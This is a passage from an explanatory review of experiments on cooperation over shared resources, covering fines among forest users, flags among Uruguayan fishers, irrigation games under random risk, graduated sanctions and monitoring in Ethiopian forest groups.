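Angelsen and Naime think Indonesians hold stronger norms of equality, and survey answers support this. Their analysis controls for trust and attitudes to risk. But they studied only one region in each country, so they cannot separate national culture from local conditions, such as the lower rate of deforestation around the Indonesian villages. They had expected frequent punishment in Peru, where communities manage forests together, but found no more there than in Brazil.

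### Fishers who could only show disapproval

People in small communities often punish with gossip or criticism rather than fines. De Melo and Piaggio (2014), in *The perils of peer punishment*, simulated such punishment in an experiment with 44 fishers from five communities near two coastal lagoons in Uruguay. In groups of four that changed every round, each fisher chose to use between one and eight nets. Each earned 354 points if the group used the number of nets that was best for everyone, and 144 if all four followed their own interest.

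In half of the rounds, fishers could pay to express disapproval of others' choices. The target lost no money but had to display a yellow, orange or red flag during the next round. Of the 190 flags, 40% went to fishers who had used fewer nets than their group's average. Much of this punishment came from three fishers who used six or more nets themselves.

Fishers who used more than five nets and then received a flag used about one net fewer in the next round, while those who received a flag after using five or fewer used 0.6 more. This resembles the forest users' reaction, but the evidence is weaker. Fishers moved towards their previous group's average even in rounds without flags, so someone far below it would probably have added nets anyway. When de Melo and Piaggio accounted for this tendency, receiving a flag made no significant difference. The largest reaction, an increase of 2.8 nets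 after a red flag, is also based on few cases, since only two of the 13 red flags went to fishers below their group's average.

The chance of receiving a flag reduced the number of nets by about 0.4 in groups that mixed two communities, but had no significant effect in groups from a single community. De Melo and Piaggio suggest that a flag matters more among near-strangers because it may be all they know about one another. Long relationships may therefore not always strengthen sanctions, though the experiment had only two sessions.

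Some fishers may also have seen nothing wrong with using many nets. A third of flags did not change what the recipient did next. The students in Xiao and Kunreuther's game seem to have had similar doubts about what deserved punishment, although their doubts came from the role of chance in the game.

### Villagers facing private and collective risk

The forest and fishing games had no random losses. Cárdenas, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Fragility of the provision of local public goods to private and collective risks*, studied such losses in a game without sanctions, played in 118 rice-growing communities in China, Colombia, Nepal and Thailand. The experimenters described the game as the upkeep of an irrigation canal. In groups of about 20, each villager had one token, worth the local equivalent of $8 if kept or $1 to every member if put in a common fund. In a group of 20, each member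 earned $20 if everyone contributed and $8 if nobody did.

After a first round without risk, the villagers played one round in which a kept token paid either $16 or nothing, and one in which a token in the fund paid every member either $2 or nothing. In both rounds the two outcomes were equally likely. Half of the communities played the private-risk round before the other one. The villagers could not talk, and they learned the results only at the end. The paper's *Supporting Information* (2016) gives the share who contributed and the share villagers expected would contribute.

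| Country | Gave, no risk | Gave, private risk | Gave, collective risk | Expected, no risk | Expected, collective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 76% | 75% | 68% | 71% | 67% |
| Colombia | 52% | 54% | 43% | 60% | 57% |
| Nepal | 79% | 71% | 65% | 66% | 61% |
| Thailand | 66% | 71% | 60% | 65% | 62% |

Collective risk lowered contributions by about 10 percentage points on average. This fits the pattern in the student experiments, since a bad draw left full contributors with nothing instead of the $8 they would have had by keeping their tokens.

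Caution alone does not explain the whole pattern. Cautious people should have contributed more to the shared fund when the private return was risky, but in that case contributions rose clearly only in Thailand and fell in Nepal. Villagers who had made more cautious choices in a lottery also did not reduce their contributions significantly more than others did under collective risk.

Unlike the players in most of the student experiments, the villagers expected one another to contribute less when the fund was at risk. This is the best evidence so far that risk can lower trust, but the effect was small. Expectations fell by about 4 points, which would explain less than half of the fall in contributions even if people had cut their own contributions by the same amount. The villagers may also have assumed that others shared their reluctance to contribute.

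Cárdenas and colleagues argue that collective risk is especially damaging because two kinds of uncertainty multiply. A villager's income from the fund depends on both how many others give and the outcome of the draw. But in this game, the number of other contributors does not change what a person gains by contributing, so the argument applies only to people who want to give when others do.

Contributions fell by about 16 points in communities where more than 30% of people earned wages outside the village, and by about 7 points elsewhere. Families with outside wages may depend less on the canal. But the communities also differed in other ways, and the link with outside work was only weakly significant when the researchers compared whole communities rather than individuals.

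### Irrigation when water or canals fail at random

On a real canal, farmers upstream can take the water before it reaches the others, a problem the villagers' game left out. *Environmental variability and collective action* (Anderies, Janssen and colleagues, 2012) included this problem in a game for groups of five, though the 105 players were students in Arizona, not farmers. In each round, players could chat, pay for the upkeep of a shared canal and then open their gates in real time. The canal delivered no water if its condition fell to 45% or below. Players could not fine or exclude one another.

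The first ten rounds were predictable. In the last ten, either the damage to the canal or the supply of water varied, by a little or a lot depending on the group. Players knew the damage, but not the water supply, when they decided how much to pay.

| What varied in rounds 11–20 | Group earnings, rounds 1–10 | Group earnings, rounds 11–20 | Highest possible, rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal damage, a little | 75.0 | 80.2 | 98.4 |
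| Canal damage, a lot | 77.2 | 70.7 | 89.7 |
| Water supply, a little | 77.2 | 73.9 | 93.9 |
| Water supply, a lot | 79.1 | 69.9 | 91.3 |

The figures are in tokens per round, and the maximum in the first ten rounds was 97.8. Large variations significantly lowered earnings, but it is uncertain whether people cooperated less. Groups facing heavy canal damage earned 79% of the maximum both before and after the damage began, but their advantage over what selfish players would have earned shrank from about 20 tokens a round to 4.

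Two groups show how a canal could fail. In one, a player near the end of the canal never paid for its upkeep and told the others that keeping 50 cents a round was enough. Another player got no water and stopped paying in some rounds. The canal stopped delivering water, and the group could not restore it without the first player's money. In the other group, which had heavy damage, members wrongly concluded that paying nothing was best, and the neglected canal then failed after a large shock. A fine might have helped the first group, but the second group needed someone to explain the game.

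Baggio, Rollins and colleagues (2015), in *Irrigation experiments in the lab*, removed the chat and made rainfall random for 80 students. In a dry round, the group's payments produced 60% less water. Variable rainfall had little effect on payments. The behaviour of upstream players mattered more than any other factor, including how trusting people had been in an earlier, separate game. This experiment had no sanctions either.

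How people react to scarcity also depends on whom they blame for it. Mantilla describes a 1987 experiment by Rutte and co-workers in which participants drew on a stock after someone else had. Participants who believed that this person had not known the stock's size split what remained equally with the next person. Those who believed that the person had known were generous when a lot remained and selfish when little did. A downstream farmer may therefore keep cooperating if they blame a dry canal on the weather, but stop if they blame the neighbours.

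### Small penalties first

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom concluded from case studies of communities managing shared resources that penalties should be graduated, with a mild penalty for a first offence and harsher ones for repeated offences. According to collective-action.info's *Preventing overexploitation of common-pool resources with sanctioning*, Fijnanda van Klingeren and Vincent Buskens found experimentally that graduated sanctions sustained cooperation better than strict ones in the long run. They found only partial support for the idea that sanctions work better when groups choose them.

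The forest users also varied their punishment, but according to the size of the offence. A player in Indonesia who cleared four plots more than the average could expect about four fines, while a player who did the same in Brazil or Peru could expect about one.

Graduated penalties have an advantage when bad luck can look like free riding. If honest members were wrongly listed as free riders 10% of the time, as in Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, a group that fined only people listed twice in a row would fine a given honest member in 1% of rounds. A constant free rider would avoid the fine only in the first round. But someone who free rode every other round would usually avoid it, so the group would have to keep track of more than the previous round.

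### Monitoring and the condition of real forests

In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld (2010) studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that manage forests their members depend on. They used an experiment to measure how many members were conditional cooperators and a survey to ask how much effort members put into monitoring, then compared both with the state of each group's forest.

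Groups with more conditional cooperators had better forests, and monitoring was a key way these members enforced cooperation. Monitoring is open to second-order free riding, as punishment is, but it also provides the kind of information that was missing in the Bonn experiment, where fines were so wasteful without it. The comparison does not prove that cooperative people saved the forests, because a healthy forest gives members more reason to guard it, and a long record of good management may lead them to expect cooperation.

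*The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management* addresses part of this problem by allowing for earlier differences between groups and for how the groups formed. Forests did best where groups had both formal rules and cooperative values. This is closer to Balliet and Van Lange's view, that punishment works better where people trust one another, than to Yamagishi's finding that distrustful people gain most from a penalty fund.

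### Stakes, relationships and overlapping causes

The field games recruited people with relevant experience, but they paid roughly one or two days' wages and kept individual choices anonymous, which left out much of how villagers depend on each other. Neighbours who quarrel over a canal may also need each other for loans, harvest work or childcare. They can withhold any of these, which makes a mild rebuke more serious than it looks and retaliation easier. The Ethiopian studies include such relationships and the real value of the forest, but they can't isolate the effect of any one remedy.

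| Study | Participants | Sanctions | Random loss | Measure of trust or expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelsen and Naime | Forest users | Fines | No | Trust, as a control |
| De Melo and Piaggio | Fishers | Flags | No | Survey question on trust |
| Cárdenas and colleagues | Rice farmers | None | Yes | Guesses in every round |
| Anderies and colleagues | Students | None | Yes | None |
| Baggio and colleagues | Students | None | Yes | Separate trust game |

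Comparing existing villages cannot easily fill the gap between the rows with sanctions and the rows with random loss. Frequent flooding may lead villages to adopt strict fines. If their canals are still in worse condition than those of safer villages, fines will seem to fail under risk even if the canals would have collapsed without them. Shared danger may also bring neighbours closer together, so fines could seem to cause cooperation that would have happened anyway.
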